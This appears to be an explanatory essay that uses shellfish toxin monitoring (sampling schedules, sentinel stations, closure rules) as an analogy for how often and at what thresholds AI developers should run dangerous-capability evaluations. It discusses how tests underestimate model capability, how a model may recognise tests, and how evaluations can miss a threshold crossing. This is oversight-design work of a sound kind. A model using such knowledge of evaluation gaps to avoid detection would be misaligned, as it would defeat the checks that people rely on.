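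When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans involve new safeguards. But if the company decides the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, it can update the alert threshold instead.

That is sometimes the right response to an outdated test, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by changing what triggers it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A published formula would help, because the developer in the running example could then raise its alert threshold of 39% only by showing that it had added tasks, measured a smaller shortfall or found new evidence about the harm.

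Anthropic's current policy has no comparable early level for AI research, though it suggests adding one "may be sensible". Such a level could be easier to measure and could trigger milder safeguards.

### Calibrating without a known standard

The shellfish comparison is weakest on calibration. A laboratory can check its mouse test against a known amount of purified toxin. AI developers can't check their evaluations against a model whose full capability they already know, because everything they know about a model's ability comes from testing or using it.

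Older models could partly show how far testing underestimates capability. Suppose last year's model scored 31% on the 200 tasks before release, and outside users with better tools have since got 38% from it. The original testers underestimated it by at least seven points, so an allowance of five points looks too small for the new model. The seven-point estimate is a minimum, because someone may still get a higher score from the old model. It may also be out of date if the new model recognises tests more often than the old one did.

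A developer can also compare a new model directly with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which a new model is acceptable if it is consistently less capable than one already judged safe enough to release. The testers don't need to know either model's true ability, provided they elicit both models' capabilities equally well. This works for a model some way behind the most capable models, but not for one stronger than anything before it, which is where the developer most needs a standard.

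Another option is to give the same model and tasks to a second team. If one team gets 39% and the other 46%, the first probably missed something. But if both get 39%, they may have missed the same things.

Developers could use human experts to help calibrate a test, comparing their scores with what they achieve in a laboratory, because people's real skills are much easier to check than a model's. Experts averaged only about 22% on the virology questions with images that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1. If competent virologists score 22%, a model that scores 20% may already know enough to be useful to a novice. But a model can match an expert's score without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, so only a trial with novices would show whether it helps them.

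### The cost of false alarms

The alert at 39% will often go off for models that are under the threshold. Suppose the five-point shortfall is exactly right and skilled users could get 45% from a model. The model would average 40% in testing, so it would trigger the alert about 59% of the time on a 200-task test. With 800 tasks and the alert at 42%, the rate would fall to about 10%. Developers therefore benefit from better tests under a cautious rule, as shellfish growers do.

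Whether a 59% rate is tolerable depends on what the alert leads to. If the developer only does more testing, a false alarm takes some staff time and perhaps causes a delay. Stronger safeguards are more disruptive. With Opus 4, Anthropic added filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous biological material. It expected that the filters would need a moderate amount of extra computing power and would inevitably block some legitimate work, though only in a narrow range of uses. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations, but the filters might still block an ordinary question from a biologist without an exemption.

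Anthropic later described the overall cost to the company as reasonable, which supports its decision to act early. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a model over the threshold, they are worth using whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of being over it. Even the formula's 95% confidence level would then be too lax, because it allows up to a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold.

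Some safeguards are much more expensive than a filter. Anthropic warned that the protections it had once planned for its higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide, citing a security standard that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". If a company had to stop work whenever it could not rule out such a level, an inconclusive test might stop it for years. The company could reasonably want more evidence before doing that than before switching on a filter. But the most expensive safeguards are meant for the most dangerous models, so a company that requires more evidence for more expensive safeguards will wait longest where a mistake would do the most harm.

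## How often shellfish are sampled, and why

A toxin test shows how toxic shellfish were on the day they were collected. If a bloom arrives, mussels that were safe on Monday can be over the limit the following week, and officials won't know until they get the results from a new sample. They therefore have to decide how long they can rely on each result.

A monitoring programme would need fewer samples if it could forecast blooms. Canadian researchers tried to forecast them after outbreaks of poisoning in 1954 and 1957. They identified the alga responsible and some of the conditions that favour it, but Prakash and colleagues report that the environmental influences were too complex for anyone to predict when shellfish would turn toxic or how toxic they would become. The authorities had to keep sampling, so they concentrated on the places and months with the most risk.

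### The Bay of Fundy scheme

Each summer, shellfish in some parts of the Bay of Fundy begin to accumulate poison a week to ten days before those elsewhere. The authorities called their sampling sites in these areas key stations. Key stations are an example of sentinels, which are sites or species that officials test because they turn toxic before others do. By 1971 there were three key stations, two in New Brunswick and one in Nova Scotia, and officials used their readings to decide when to start sampling more widely.

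Officials sampled the key stations every two weeks from November to April and weekly the rest of the year. They sorted the bay's shellfish areas into three classes by their history. The table gives the rules for each class, with toxin in micrograms per 100 grams.

| Class | Usual toxicity | Sampling | Permitted harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Seldom toxic, and always below 80 | Weekly while a key station is above 80 | Any use below 80; canning only from 80 to 160; none above 160 |
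| II | Below 80 for most of the year, but sometimes high in summer | Weekly from June to September | Same as Class I |
| III | Often high for long periods | Weekly from June to September | Canning only, below 160, and only if key stations show no imminent rise |

Canners could use clams with higher toxin levels because canning removes most of the poison. In tests, raw clams scoring below 200 regularly produced cans with no detectable toxin, so the limit of 160 left some margin.

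If one Class II area tested above 160, officials closed every Class II area. This was reasonable in the Bay of Fundy, where extreme tides mix the water so well that toxicity tends to rise and fall everywhere at about the same time. It also kept the number of samples down. Officials took 404 in the bay in 1969, compared with 830 in the St Lawrence region, where the affected coast was very long and neighbouring areas followed different patterns.

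Fresh shucked clams needed stricter rules because they would have spoiled while the plant waited for a test result. Officials closed Class II areas to this trade as soon as readings began to rise at a key station or at any Class II station. Inspectors visited the shucking plants almost daily and sampled the packs whenever key stations were above 44.

Toxicity varied with the exact location as well as the date. In August 1945, clams at the mouth of Lepreau Basin contained about 2,350 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams, while those three-quarters of a mile upstream contained 240. Even on a single beach, clams near the low-water mark were on average 27% more toxic than those halfway up. Officials therefore chose sampling stations where experience had shown the worst conditions in their area.

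A sentinel station can stop being reliable. Head Harbour, on Campobello Island, gave dependable warnings for the New Brunswick side from the early 1940s to the mid-1950s. It then became unreliable, for reasons nobody understood, and officials replaced it with two stations, Lepreau Basin and Crow Harbour. Officials can't easily detect such a failure from the sentinel's readings alone, because a low reading might mean that the whole bay is safe or that another area has turned toxic first. They need at least some samples from other places to tell the difference.

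### European and American schedules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* makes weekly toxin tests the default during harvesting. An authority may test less often if a risk assessment suggests a very low risk of toxic episodes in a particular area or species. It must test more often if the assessment suggests weekly sampling would not be enough. It must also review the assessment periodically, though the regulation sets no interval.

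If European authorities know which of several shellfish species in an area accumulates toxin fastest, they may test only that species, as a sentinel. If its toxin level is within the limit, growers can harvest the whole group. If the level is over the limit, growers can harvest the other species only after separate tests show that they are safe. Mussels are often the sentinel. In eastern Canada, they accumulated toxin faster and in greater amounts than other shellfish.

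The US programme leaves the interval to the states. These are the schedules for mussels that five of them described to the ISSC workshop in 2017:

| State | Usual interval | When toxin rises |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Monthly from November to February, then weekly | Up to twice a week |
| California | Weekly | Up to twice a week once toxin is detectable |
| Massachusetts | Weekly from April to October | More often |
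| Washington | Every two weeks | Weekly |
| Oregon | Twice a month | More often |

Washington samples only every two weeks, although it ordered 263 closures in ten years. It has about 80 sentinel mussel sites in Puget Sound and the coastal bays, some of which it uses only from May to September. When any of them shows raised toxin, companies that want to harvest nearby must submit their own shellfish for testing. Having many sites close together can partly make up for the long interval, because a bloom that arrives just after one site is sampled may show up at the next, provided that officials don't sample them all on the same day.

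Alaska has too much coast for either approach, so it tests shellfish before each harvest. For geoducks, which are large burrowing clams, the state opens an area only after an acceptable sample, and usually for less than ten hours. That leaves little time for the test result to go out of date, but testing before each harvest would be impractical for a mussel farm that sells every day.

### Calculating the interval

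The states mostly choose their sampling intervals based on local history. A 2017 proposal, reproduced in the ISSC report, would revise the US guidance so that authorities also consider how fast toxin levels can rise and how long it takes to collect samples and get results. These factors can be combined in a simple formula.

Suppose the toxin in a bay's mussels doubles every d days. Officials take a sample every T days, and the turnaround time, from taking a sample to acting on the result, is L days. If today's reading is R, the toxin could reach this level before they act on the next one:

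R × 2^((T + L) ÷ d)

With a reading of 40, weekly samples, a turnaround of two days and a doubling time of three days, that is:

40 × 2^((7 + 2) ÷ 3) = 40 × 8 = 320 micrograms per 100 grams

The mussels were at half the limit when officials sampled them and at four times the limit nine days later. At that rate, officials would have to act on any reading of 10 or more to be sure of acting before the toxin reached the limit of 80. The mouse test can't detect levels that low, because the Ottawa laboratory's mice did not react to anything below 44.

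The next table gives the highest reading that officials could safely leave until the next scheduled sample, again with a two-day turnaround.

| Sampling | Doubles in 3 days | Doubles in 7 days | Doubles in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| Weekly | 10 | 33 | 51 |
| Twice a week | 22 | 46 | 61 |

The mouse test cannot detect toxin below about 44 micrograms, so it can give warning in time only where the action threshold is higher than that. California samples only weekly until toxin is detectable. Mussels with an undetected 43 micrograms could reach about 105 before officials acted on the next sample if toxin doubled every seven days, but only about 67 if it doubled every 14 days.

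When samples are far apart, sampling more often helps more than getting results faster. If toxin levels double every three days and samples are taken weekly, cutting the laboratory's turnaround from two days to one raises the safe reading from 10 to about 13. Sampling twice a week with the two-day turnaround raises it to 22. Changing the test can also help, since the chemical method is sensitive enough to allow a trigger of 10.

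The three-day doubling time is an assumption. The closest measurement in Prakash and colleagues comes from algae, not shellfish. Extracts of plankton from Head Harbour contained 154 micrograms of toxin per 100 millilitres on 24 July 1961 and 2,560 a week later, a doubling time of about 1.7 days. Toxin in mussel flesh may rise more slowly because mussels need time to filter their food. Two samples are very little evidence, but they suggest that three days is not absurdly pessimistic.

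The formula describes a bad case, since most low readings are not followed by a bloom. Its largest figures are the least reliable, because no bloom keeps doubling for long. An authority that treated every reading of 10 as an emergency would do a lot of unnecessary testing.

A sentinel can make a weekly schedule much safer. If it turns toxic s days before the other areas, and those areas then follow the same path, their toxin level when officials act on the sentinel's next result is:

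R × 2^((T + L − s) ÷ d)

A key station in the Bay of Fundy gave at least a week's warning. With s = 7 and the other figures as before, a reading of 40 at the key station means that the other areas will have reached only about 63 when officials act, instead of 320. The highest safe reading at the key station rises from 10 to 50, which the mouse test could just detect. This may help to explain why weekly sampling with a fairly insensitive test worked there. The benefit depended heavily on the choice of station, because the other areas would again reach 320 if the key station stopped giving early warning.

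### The Scottish risk assessment

Scotland has used the exception in the European regulation to test some areas less than once a week. Officials group its roughly 165 harvesting areas into "pods" with similar waters. They sample one site in each pod, and if that site is over the limit, they close the whole pod. In 2020 they sampled 79 pods, at intervals ranging from weekly to monthly.

To check whether those intervals were still safe, Potts, Mayer and colleagues, in *Risk Assessment of the Scottish Monitoring Programme for Marine Biotoxins in Shellfish*, analysed 20 years of results, including 37,429 mussel samples. They wanted the probability p that mussels from a given place would be over a limit in a given week of the year. Many pods had too few samples to analyse alone, so the researchers combined them, leaving 25 groups and 15 single pods. Their model was:

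ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = seasonal curve for the group + average level for the group + effect of the year

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The seasonal curve is smooth because the risk in one week is usually close to the risk in the next. The year effect lets the risk differ from year to year, but the researchers calculated the schedules for an average year.

They then calculated the risk of non-detection, which is the chance that shellfish are over the limit in a given week without anyone knowing. They assumed that a clean test guarantees safety for one week. If p is 4% in every week of a four-week period, the risk works out as follows:

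- **Weekly sampling:** zero, because a test covers every week.
- **Fortnightly sampling:** two weeks have no test, so the average risk is (4% + 4%) ÷ 4 = 2%.
- **Sampling every four weeks:** three weeks have no test, so it is (4% + 4% + 4%) ÷ 4 = 3%.

When p varied within the period, the researchers assumed that the untested weeks were the riskiest. Scotland aims to keep the risk below 1%, so an area needs a test only every four weeks if p is below about 1.3%, every two weeks if p is between about 1.3% and 2%, and every week if p is above 2%.

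The 1% target limits how often people could buy toxic shellfish. Where toxin is rare, officials can meet it and still miss most toxic weeks. For example, if p is 1% all year, sampling every four weeks gives a risk of only 0.75%, even though three-quarters of the toxic weeks have no test.

The existing schedule passed for paralytic toxins. The risk of failing to detect mussels with toxins at or above the legal limit was below 0.9% in every group and month. The researchers preferred to plan around half the limit as a precaution, and a few places failed by that standard. The highest risk was 1.9%, in Harris and Uist in midsummer.

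About 8% of mussel samples were at or over the limit for lipophilic toxins, the fat-soluble group that includes okadaic acid and azaspiracids, compared with 1% for paralytic toxins. In Orkney, officials switched from weekly tests in November to monthly tests in December, when the estimated risk of missing toxic mussels was 5.2%.

Potts and colleagues recommended testing mussels in Orkney for lipophilic toxins every week of the year. They also found places where officials could test less often. At Basta in northern Shetland, officials tested mussels for paralytic toxins weekly in May, June and September, but the model's results suggested that one test every four weeks would be enough all year.

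No Pacific oyster samples had exceeded the limit for paralytic toxins before 2015, but ten did between 2015 and 2020. Officials had been testing oysters for these toxins only once a month because the previous review had found the risk very low. The researchers recommended weekly or fortnightly tests in some areas, mainly in spring and early summer. A schedule based on past results can become too lax when conditions change, which is a good reason for the periodic reviews that the European rule requires.

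The recommended schedules are less certain than they look. If the researchers had used the upper end of their confidence intervals instead of their best estimates, most groups would have needed weekly tests for much of the year. The data may also understate some risks, because officials who close a pod for one toxin stop testing it for the others. They may miss a peak in paralytic toxins, for example, during a long closure for okadaic acid. The researchers suggested continuing to test for all the toxins during closures.

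The assumption that weekly sampling is completely safe is more important. The researchers acknowledged making it for simplicity, but the interval formula shows how it could fail in a fast bloom. Their method can show where weekly tests are unnecessary but never where they are too infrequent, although the European regulation requires authorities to test more often in that case.

Checking the assumption would require measuring how quickly toxin rises in mussels. The Scottish records are not ideal for this, because the laboratories used quick screening tests first and often did not measure exact amounts below half the limit. Potts and colleagues also classified each result only as above or below a limit. They noted that a model of actual toxin levels would be more informative but much harder to build.

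### What algae counts add

Toxic algae have to be in the water before mussels can eat them, so checking water samples under a microscope can sometimes reveal a risk before any toxin test does. Under the European regulation, authorities must monitor plankton as well as shellfish. If they detect a change that could make shellfish toxic, they must test the flesh more often or close the area as a precaution until they have results.

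Scotland counts algae at about half its pods. It treats 40 cells of *Alexandrium* per litre as a warning of paralytic toxins, 100 cells of *Dinophysis* as a warning of lipophilic toxins, and 50,000 cells of *Pseudo-nitzschia* as a warning of domoic acid. Florida tests shellfish or water for domoic acid only when the *Pseudo-nitzschia* count reaches a million. This twentyfold difference suggests that a cell count alone is a poor measure of danger.

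Algae of the same kind can be toxic in one place and harmless in another. Prakash and colleagues compared cultures from the Bay of Fundy and from an estuary near Plymouth in England, which they considered a single species because they looked so similar. The Canadian algae were always highly toxic to mice, while the English ones were not toxic at all. This may also be why many algae warnings in the Scottish records were not followed by toxic shellfish. At Dales Voe in Shetland, *Alexandrium* reached the warning level in about 60% of water samples in May and June. Yet in the model, the risk that monthly testing would miss mussels with even half the limit for paralytic toxins was practically zero.

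False reassurance is more dangerous. Potts and colleagues found many occasions when mussels were over the limit for lipophilic toxins while *Dinophysis* was below its warning level. Mussels retain these toxins for a long time, so they can stay poisonous after the algae have gone. Paralytic toxins can persist too, especially in the cold. Mussels from Les Méchins in Quebec contained 1,804 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams in November 1969 and still had 1,012 the following March.

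Counts can also change quickly. At Head Harbour in 1962, researchers found 4,400 cells per litre on 20 August, 19,100 four days later and 2,000 a week after that. Sampling only on the first and last of those dates would have missed the peak. The mussels had been filtering the water throughout, so their flesh gives a better record of what passed through the bay. Some algae are hard to count. Scotland does not monitor *Azadinium*, the source of azaspiracids, because it is too small and indistinct to identify quickly under a microscope.

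Most of the states at the 2017 workshop that counted the algae behind paralytic toxins used the counts to guide their testing, and didn't normally close an area because of them. The main exception is *Karenia brevis*, which causes neurotoxic poisoning on the Gulf coast. The US programme allows a state to close an area without testing the shellfish if the count is above 5,000 cells per litre. Alabama doesn't routinely test its oysters for toxins, and it closes all its waters when a count is above that level. It waits for the count to fall, then tests the oysters before reopening the waters.

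## How often to evaluate an AI model

The water in a bay changes whether or not anyone is harvesting, so shellfish authorities sample it on a regular schedule. An AI model changes mainly when its developer trains it further or gives it new tools. Developers have therefore tied their evaluations to both dates and events, such as a release or a large increase in computing power.

### What the policies and laws require

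Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to evaluate its models both after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so halving a run's operations while doubling the efficiency of its method leaves effective compute unchanged. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar figures.

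| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after finishing one round three days late. It said the extra days had let its teams get better performance from the models, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best.

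The companies have since replaced these figures with looser rules. GovAI reports that Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to evaluate every frontier model before release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. OpenAI must also reassess a model if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable, or if a change such as releasing the weights makes the earlier findings out of date. Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds and publishes no fixed interval.

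Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, compute, the stage of development or the tools a model can use. They must normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, and sooner if new tools or further training materially change what it can do.

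California's Senate Bill 53 sets no testing interval. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.

Looser rules let a company test a model when the tests are likely to find something. But without a deadline, Anthropic could not have reported in 2024 that its testing was three days late. If a company chooses its own trigger points for testing, outsiders can't tell whether it is late.

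### Compute as the clock

A compute trigger is easy to apply, but it misses gains that come from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. These include models that advanced the frontier. California's law applies from 10²⁶ operations, so testing triggered by that figure alone could miss some of the most capable models.

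Patel and Han (2026) measured part of this effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, an operation in 2025 achieved as much as 44 did in 2019. The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the figure for the largest models may be quite different.

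Effective compute was meant to solve this problem. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so it takes 7.6 months to grow fourfold, while raw compute, which triples in a year, takes about 15 months. If better methods raised the growth in effective compute to 81-fold a year while raw compute still only tripled, a trigger based on effective compute would require a test every 3.8 months, but one based on raw compute would still require a test only about every 15 months.

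A model's capability is difficult to measure. One approach is to use pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Pretraining loss can therefore miss differences in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

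Compute still works as a minimum trigger for testing. A developer that uses four times as much as before has good reason to test the resulting model, but using less doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Faster progress between tests

A calendar interval has a different weakness, which is that models change more between evaluations when they improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A compute trigger would therefore not have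 adjusted for it.

The estimate is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, gives a central figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

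At 1.9 times the old pace, the six-month interval that Anthropic chose in October 2024 would allow as much progress between evaluations as 11.4 months did before (9 to 17 months, using the confidence interval). To limit progress between evaluations to what six months used to allow, Anthropic would have to test about every 3.2 months, which is almost exactly the interval it had abandoned as too short.

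Progress may already have been speeding up when Anthropic made that change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's main capability index to April 2024. METR's baseline starts a month earlier, so the doubling METR found would come largely on top of that acceleration.

Neither estimate necessarily applies to biology. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that the measures showing acceleration are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training. Ideally, a developer would use the growth it measures on its own test of the dangerous capability.

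### Allowing for growth in the running example

The developer with the 200-task test chose an alert threshold of 39% to allow for chance and imperfect elicitation. It must now also allow for growth in the model's capabilities, because it keeps training the model between tests. If it tests every six weeks and needs another two weeks to get the results and act on them, it must allow for about two months of growth, because the interval and the turnaround time both count, as they do with mussels.

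Growth is easier to handle in log-odds than in percentage points. The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of 0. Percentage scores must level off as they approach 100, but log-odds have no ceiling, so a steady improvement can add the same amount every month.

The developer assumes growth of 0.15 a month, which over a year would take a model from 14% to 50%. Over two months, the log-odds rise by 0.30. A model that will reach the capability threshold of 50% by then has log-odds of −0.30 today, which corresponds to:

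1 ÷ (1 + e^0.30) = 42.6%

The developer puts that figure in place of 50% in its earlier formula:

x + 1.645√(x(1 − x) ÷ 200) + 0.05 < 0.426

The highest score that satisfies this is about 32%, or 64 tasks. If progress doubles to 0.30 a month, the model must be below 35.4% today, and the alert threshold falls to about 25%, or 50 tasks. To keep the threshold at 32%, the developer would have to cut the two months to one.

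| Interval plus turnaround | Growth of 0.15 a month | Growth of 0.30 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 32% |
| 2 months | 32% | 25% |
| 3 months | 29% | 19% |
| 6 months | 19% | 6% |

An alert at 6% would be almost useless because nearly any capable model would trigger it, and the formula is only rough at such low scores. A developer that could test only twice a year would need easier tasks that show progress earlier, just as an authority that rarely samples mussels needs a test that can detect very low levels of toxin.

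Faster testing can also be less thorough. Suppose the developer halves the two months by rushing, and its testers now fall ten points short of skilled users instead of five. At the faster pace of growth, the alert threshold would be 27%, barely better than the 25% without rushing. Anthropic's worry about rushed elicitation was therefore reasonable. The developer gets the full benefit only if it speeds up without losing quality, for example by writing its tools and booking its experts before the model is ready.

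Some evidence takes longer than that to produce. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, which would use up the two months before anyone analysed the results. Outside review can take longer still. METR published its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the mid-July date of the models it covered. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as about seven months did before. Such a review can help a developer correct its methods, but it comes too late to inform the decision on whether to release those models.

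### A formal model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how late a set of tests will reveal that AI has crossed a threshold. They put danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity, k, at each level. The tests can miss a capability but never report one that isn't there. If the true level is y, the threshold is y\* and sensitivity is constant, the chance of having detected the crossing is:

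1 − e^(−k(y − y\*))

In one example, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. The more sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after half a step on average. A set a quarter as sensitive has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing completely, and takes 1.5 steps on average when it does detect it.

The results become much worse if the tests cover little above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues sharply cut the sensitivity above level 6, the weaker set's chance of missing the crossing rose to 40%. A developer that writes tasks only up to its threshold has one narrow chance to notice a model passing it. But if it writes only difficult tasks, it can't see the trend in earlier models that it needs to estimate growth.

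Bova and colleagues' model doesn't give a recommended interval between evaluations. It assumes that running the same tests again on an unchanged AI model gives the same results, so testing more often can't make up for insensitive tests. They also found it hard to work out how sensitive real evaluations are, and their numbers are purely illustrative.

### Looking for a sentinel

In the Bay of Fundy, officials monitored a few key stations where shellfish turned toxic early, and used the results to decide when to sample everywhere else. A developer can't run expert exercises every week, so it would benefit from a similar early sign of when to run them.

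A developer can run cheap automated tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and start the slower work when a score passes a set level. OpenAI's 2025 framework works roughly this way, with automated tests that can lead to deeper investigation. But such tests become less useful as models improve. METR's time-horizon test estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes that test as nearly saturated. The set had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The resulting 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to tell a modest improvement from a large one. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were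 reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

Another option is to train a small model first, using the same methods and data, and test that. A good sentinel becomes dangerous before the others, but a small model is usually less capable than the large one, so the developer has to extrapolate from its score. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this can fail because some new methods help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The small model's score would barely reflect the change that made the large model dangerous. Anthropic's August Risk Report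 lists a related limitation, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Pretraining loss is available even earlier, before reinforcement learning starts, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that a logarithmic measure of loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. This is a strong reason to test more often, but it doesn't mean that dangerous abilities are growing seven times faster, because the measure has no fixed relation to them and OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code.

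Developers can also monitor their own operations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. A sharp rise in the share of research done by AI might warn of faster progress before it shows up in any model.

It is probably best to base how often to test on loss and research automation, and to use automated tests on checkpoints to decide when to call in the experts. Small models are more useful for checking whether a new training method has unexpected effects.

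### Noticing that a sentinel has failed

Officials in the Bay of Fundy eventually replaced a key station that had stopped giving reliable warnings. A developer could easily miss the same failure in its cheap test if it runs the full evaluation only when that test raises an alarm. It would discover the false alarms but not the dangerous models that the cheap test passed.

The developer therefore needs to run some full evaluations even when the sentinel gives no warning, and to write down beforehand what score the sentinel predicts. Suppose a small model predicts that three larger models will score 30%, 34% and 38%, and they actually score 31%, 35% and 47%. The first two errors could easily be due to chance. The third is nine points, about 2.6 times the standard error of the 200-task test, so the developer should stop relying on the prediction until it finds out why. If the developer runs only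 a few full evaluations a year, the sentinel could be wrong for months before a comparison revealed it.

Tracking several sentinels can reveal a problem sooner. Epoch AI analysed four capability measures in April and found that progress on three clearly accelerated when developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks, did not. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the test allowed only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. It also had little data on this measure from before the change. A developer that tracked only the fourth measure would have seen steady progress and had no reason to test more often.

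People sometimes change how they take part in a test. In an update on its study of how much AI helps software developers, METR (2026) found that it was systematically missing the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and was likely also missing data on the most active AI users. Its estimate had therefore probably become a lower bound on how much AI helps. METR identified the main cause by interviewing and surveying the developers, and could not have done so from the scores alone.

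### New training runs and new tools

The calculation for the running example assumes that capability grows smoothly. A mussel becomes toxic over days of filtering water, but a developer can replace one model with a much stronger one overnight. One forum analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is titled *Over eight months of progress in two*. In the running example, eight months of growth would raise the log-odds by 1.2, rather than the 0.30 the developer allowed for. If skilled users could get 42% from one model, they could get 71% from the next. To allow for such a jump, the developer would have to lower its alert threshold to about 14%.

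An AI developer would do better to treat each new training run as unknown until tested, much as Alaska tests geoducks before each harvest. It could test checkpoints during the run and complete a full evaluation before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model widely. If it waits until release, the model may go untested for a long time. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's published data include three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale.

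A released model needs a different schedule because it can become more capable while its weights stay the same. Mussels stop taking in algae once they are harvested, so a later bloom can't make a batch that passed testing at the dock toxic. But developers and users can give a released model better search tools, let it make more attempts or connect it to laboratory software. A developer can retest the model before making such changes itself, but outsiders who make them have no reason to tell the developer.

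A calendar interval makes sense for those changes. Suppose skilled users can get a model to score 45% on the day of its release, and better tools add 0.05 a month to the log-odds of that score. The model would reach 50% after four months without further training, so the developer would have to repeat the test before then, using the best tools users had found by that time.

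## Closing and reopening a harvest area

One reading at the limit is enough to close a harvest area, but most authorities want at least two clean readings before they reopen it. They differ widely on how long to wait. After a first clean sample, an area in the European Union can reopen in two days, while one in Massachusetts must stay closed for at least two weeks.

### What closes an area

FDA's 2023 guide requires a state to close a harvest area when toxin reaches the limit. It also lets the state close the area as a precaution based on a quick screening test or an algae count, as set out in the state's management plan. The older rules, which ISSC reproduced in 2017, included a fixed closure trigger of 5,000 cells of *Karenia brevis* per litre. The 2023 closure levels are all toxin concentrations, so a state that wants to act on a cell count should set a threshold in its own plan.

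A state can lift a precautionary closure immediately if an approved test finds toxin below the limit, or if further screening or algae counts show that the closure was unnecessary. If a strip test is positive on Tuesday and the laboratory finds toxin below the limit on Thursday, the growers lose two days. If reopening required two or three weekly samples, every false alarm would close the area for weeks, and officials would probably become more reluctant to act on early signs.

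Some closures do not require a toxin reading. Maine closes whole regions to mussel harvesting in early May each year. The state told the 2017 workshop that this gives the best protection in remote areas and lets it concentrate its sampling on the most important commercial shellfish. Washington also closes an area after a reported illness.

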